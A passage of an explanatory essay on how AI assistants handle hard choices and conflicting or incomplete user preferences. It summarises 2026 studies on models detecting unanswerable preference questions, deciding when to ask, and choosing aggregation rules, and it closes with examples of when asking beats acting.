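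He suggests giving an agent several permissible sets of weights and letting it prefer an option only if that option scores higher under every set. Suppose Lisbon gets 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona gets the reverse. Lisbon leads by 0.3 if cost has a weight of 0.55 and architecture 0.45, and Barcelona leads by 0.3 if the weights are swapped, so the agent prefers neither. Each city still leads under one set if Lisbon's cost score rises to 8.1, as it should for a hard choice. The designer still has to decide which weights are permissible. If the weight for cost could only range from 0.51 to 0.55, Lisbon would lead under every set and the agent would treat the choice as easy.

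Wang's own proposal suggests that designers could remove the obstacle by building these agents differently. His main argument concerns systems such as a self-driving car's planning software. He accepts that it doesn't apply directly to language models, which can easily describe a choice as hard. But he doubts that these models could learn to identify hard choices reliably from people's behaviour, because someone who books a trip to Lisbon may have preferred it or picked it arbitrarily.

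Recognising a hard choice does not resolve it. A person can deliberate until she prefers one option, and she may change her priorities in the process. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent revise its objectives in a similar way, and he is unsure whether anyone should build one. An assistant acting for somebody else can more simply leave the deliberation to that person.

### Do language models notice a gap?

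In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B questions that people's stated preferences either answered or left open. In the main comparison, the preferences covered 50 or more items, and the researchers asked each model each type of question 30 times. The models did much worse when the right response was that the preferences didn't determine an answer, and in several settings they almost never gave that response.

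Some questions gave a person's ranking of individual items and asked the model which of two bundles she prefers. Her ranking doesn't settle this if one bundle contains her favourite item and the other contains twenty items she likes less. All four models almost always picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it held one item and the other held twenty. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption, though it is a substantial one, because it means no quantity of other items can make up for losing her favourite.

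Other questions listed only some of a person's comparisons and asked whether the person prefers one item to another. To answer, a model has to look for a chain of comparisons that connects the two items, such as A over B and B over C. When there was no chain, Claude and Gemini often ranked the items anyway, sometimes by counting how many comparisons each had won. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call items unranked when a chain did connect them.

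Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer choice helped on some tasks. On the questions about chains, it made Gemini better at spotting gaps, but it led Claude to choose that answer even when the preferences settled the question. When the models could write and run code, they still got every unanswerable bundle question wrong, because they wrote their assumption into the program.

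### Do they ask only when they need to?

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching pairs. In some tasks, one person's preference between two options is missing. If the same apartment is best whichever option that person prefers, the model should choose it without asking. If the best apartment depends on the missing preference, the model should ask. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commute limits, asking about tastes won't help, and the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

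The researchers wrote the tasks in pairs, so that a question or a change to the limits was necessary in one and unnecessary in the other. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of 4,320 tasks, and got both halves of a pair right 85.6% of the time. Its errors were very lopsided:

| | Wrong when it should have acted | Wrong when it should have asked or changed the limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 303 of 2,160 | 18 of 2,160 |
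| Claude Sonnet 5 | 468 of 2,160 | 83 of 2,160 |

This seems to contradict Hosseini and colleagues, whose models mostly committed to an answer too readily. Li and colleagues tested newer models, but they also listed asking among the permitted responses, while Hosseini and colleagues' main questions did not mention that an answer might be missing. How often a model leaves a matter open may therefore depend heavily on whether the prompt presents that as an option. When Li and colleagues spelled out exactly what a response had to contain in a further test, GPT-6 Astra's success on pairs rose from 76.7% to 98.3%. Many of its errors evidently came from the instructions, not from an inability to tell when a question mattered.

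Models can also make good use of the answers they get. On 540 tasks that could not go ahead without a question or a change to the limits, GPT-6 Astra took the right first step, received a reply and reached a correct final action 99.1% of the time.

### Who decides how to combine the ratings

When a model does have to combine conflicting preferences, somebody must choose the rule. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, studied this with pairs of users who had to agree on one of five options. In one case, they gave these ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

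| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, but the first user rated it 1. Option D has the highest minimum rating. Du collected 1,200 sets of ratings for which choosing the highest total and choosing the highest minimum lead to different options. Half were randomly generated and half were taken from people's film ratings. Three models then made recommendations under three instructions. The first asked for a joint recommendation. The second told the model not to decide how to trade off the two users' preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third authorised the model to choose a reasonable approach and asked it to explain briefly.

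| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended one option without asking** | | | |
| Nobody mentioned who chooses the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The user kept the choice | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| The user delegated the choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Picked the highest total after delegation** | | | |
| Random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

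When instructed to leave the choice to users, the models almost always set out what each approach would recommend and asked which one to use. The instruction did not make them generally reluctant to answer, since they still recommended an option in 83–100% of cases where both users had the same favourite. But the instruction told them to consult, so the result mainly shows that they can follow it. When they weren't given the instruction, they settled the trade-off without asking in over 93% of cases, which is more revealing.

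The models also did not agree on a rule when the choice was delegated to them. In the case above, GPT and Qwen recommended C, and Claude recommended D. All three applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so poor arithmetic does not explain the difference. Each model was also inconsistent across repeated requests. When Du repeated an identical request without saying who should choose the rule, Claude's pick changed in 20.4% of cases, GPT's in 8.0% and Qwen's in 10.0%.

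The same arithmetic applies if the two rows are one woman's ratings of five holidays, one made on a working day and the other at the weekend. An assistant that adds up the ratings picks holiday C, and one that avoids the worst rating picks D. The reasons for choosing a rule would differ, though. Fairness is a reason to pick D when the ratings come from two people, but one woman may prefer to risk a bad mood for the chance of a wonderful trip, and the assistant can ask her whether she does.

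### When acting is better than asking

Developers' instructions leave much of this to their models' judgment. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models directs Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec favour a robust answer or a safe guess when a user's intentions are unclear, with stated assumptions and questions where appropriate. Neither approach settles what to do when a user reaches different conclusions on reflection at different times.

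Asking is not always practical or worthwhile. Wang observes that a self-driving car may face many hard choices on a single journey, such as how to distribute small risks among the people around it. Asking the driver to make each one would defeat the purpose of the car and could cause a crash. For minor choices, asking may not be worth the trouble. Wang thinks it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not between fighting for one's country and caring for one's mother.

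The wording of a question can also decide the answer. If a user planned to eat an apple but now wants chocolate, "Do you want to keep to your plan?" favours the apple, and "What do you feel like?" favours the chocolate. Even when a model carefully sets out two approaches, it chooses which two to mention. A user with no view about adding up ratings may pick whichever approach sounds kinder.

While the assistant waits for a reply, a default takes effect. If a woman can't decide how to invest her pension, her contributions go into the default fund, and the employer or developer who chose that fund influences her retirement without resolving her conflict. An assistant that leaves a conflict open should therefore tell her what will happen if she does nothing and the deadline for deciding.

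The assistant should act without asking when the user's answer would not change what it does, or when waiting would harm her more than a wrong guess. Suppose she asks for a train to a morning meeting and says she wants both to sleep late and to arrive early. If only one train with seats left would get her there on time, the assistant should book it without asking her how much she values sleep.

Asking is better than deciding for the person when the answer would change the action, the action is hard to undo and there is time to wait. Suppose a singer has chronic pain, and an operation would end it but might damage her voice. On some days she tells the assistant that she wants the operation, and on others she says that she could not bear to lose her singing. The surgeon has a date free in two months and will let her cancel until the week before. The assistant can reserve the date, tell her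 it has, and ask her again before the deadline. If she still doesn't know, it can ask the surgeon for a later date.
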